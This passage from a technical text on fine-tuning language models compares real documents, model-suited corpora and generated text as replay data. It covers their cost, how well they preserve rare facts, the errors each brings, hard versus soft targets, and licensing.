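| Availability | Mostly limited to fully open models | Easy to obtain | Any model the developer can run |
| Cost before training | Selecting text | Selecting text that suits the model | Generating text |
| Rare facts | Developer can search for them | Developer can search, but the model may not know them | Only those that sampling or prompts bring out |
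| Errors | Those in the documents | Those in the documents, plus unfamiliar habits | The model's own |
| Legal rights | Depend on each document | Depend on each document | Depend on the model's licence and any copied passages |

Generating text for ordinary fine-tuning costs little. Xu and colleagues' cost estimate for generated dialogues suggests that 600,000 tokens, the size of Bethune and colleagues' corpus, would be very cheap to generate. The cost matters more when the new data runs to billions of tokens.

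The main advantage of a real corpus for preserving rare facts is that a developer can search it. Random samples of real text miss rare facts just as random samples of generated text do, but a developer who needs a model to remember particular drug interactions can find documents about them and replay those, without relying on the model to state the interactions correctly.

Training on real text avoids the model's own errors only if it uses hard targets, because soft targets come from the reference model no matter who wrote the text. A developer who wants to correct errors while preserving everything else might use hard targets on checked documents and soft targets on the rest of the replay text.

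Licensing can determine which replay data a developer uses, regardless of these differences. Locai Labs chose Nemotron partly because institutions could inspect its training data, and the company released all its own training data under open licences. A publicly available document may not be licensed for reuse or for publication in a new dataset. Generated text avoids copying a corpus directly, but a model can reproduce memorised passages, and their source is hard to check when the model's developer hasn't disclosed the training data.
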